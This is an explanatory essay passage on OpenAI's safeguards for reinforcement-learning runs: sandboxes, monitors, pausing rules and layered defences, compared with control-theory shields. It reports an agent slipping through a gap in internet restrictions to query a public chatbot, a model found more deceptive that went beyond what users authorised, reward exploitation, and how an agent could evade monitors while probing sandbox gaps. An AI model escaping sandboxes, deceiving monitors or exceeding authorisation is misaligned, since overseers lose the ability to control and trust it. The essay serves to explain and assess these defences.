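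The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the recommendations. Developers should stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should hide the models' step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the agents train. A live monitor should alert staff and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The recommendations cover only reinforcement learning runs, so developers need a separate argument that the finished model is safe to deploy.

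These measures have the same functions as the parts of a shield, but the evidence behind them is different.

| | Shield for a water tank | OpenAI's training safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What can happen | Bounds on the flow of water | Engineers' understanding of what agents can reach from the sandbox |
| What counts as failure | A formula | Behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft, which automated systems look for |
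| Evidence of safety | The solution of a game | Attempts to break out, monitoring and human review |
| Response to danger | Blocks the action in advance | Raises an alert and pauses the run |

The sandbox is the closest of these to a known dynamics model. Engineers can't predict everything an agent might do on the internet, but they can try to make the internet unreachable. As with a shield, a single omission can invalidate the safety argument. In September, an agent got through one such gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described virtual machines and network barriers that cut whole computing clusters off from the internet, with the company's strongest models repeatedly trying to get out.

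Failed escape attempts are useful evidence, but they can't show that the risk is zero. An agent might make thousands of attempts in one run, and a more capable successor might try something new. Results from the old model don't bound the new one's success rate without a further assumption about how much has changed.

Pausing is a better backup policy for a training run than for a car, because a paused run normally does no further damage, but the pause has to happen in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under rules introduced in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together these steps could take an hour, in which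 an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions. The automatic pause recommended in September would shorten this delay, but it couldn't undo a message that had already left the sandbox.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. If a sandbox and a monitor each missed one dangerous action in a hundred, and their failures were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past both. A capable agent could make the failures coincide by looking for a gap in the sandbox and hiding its intentions from the monitor. A safety case that multiplies the two probabilities therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor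 and tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses each capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture some improvements in reasoning. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
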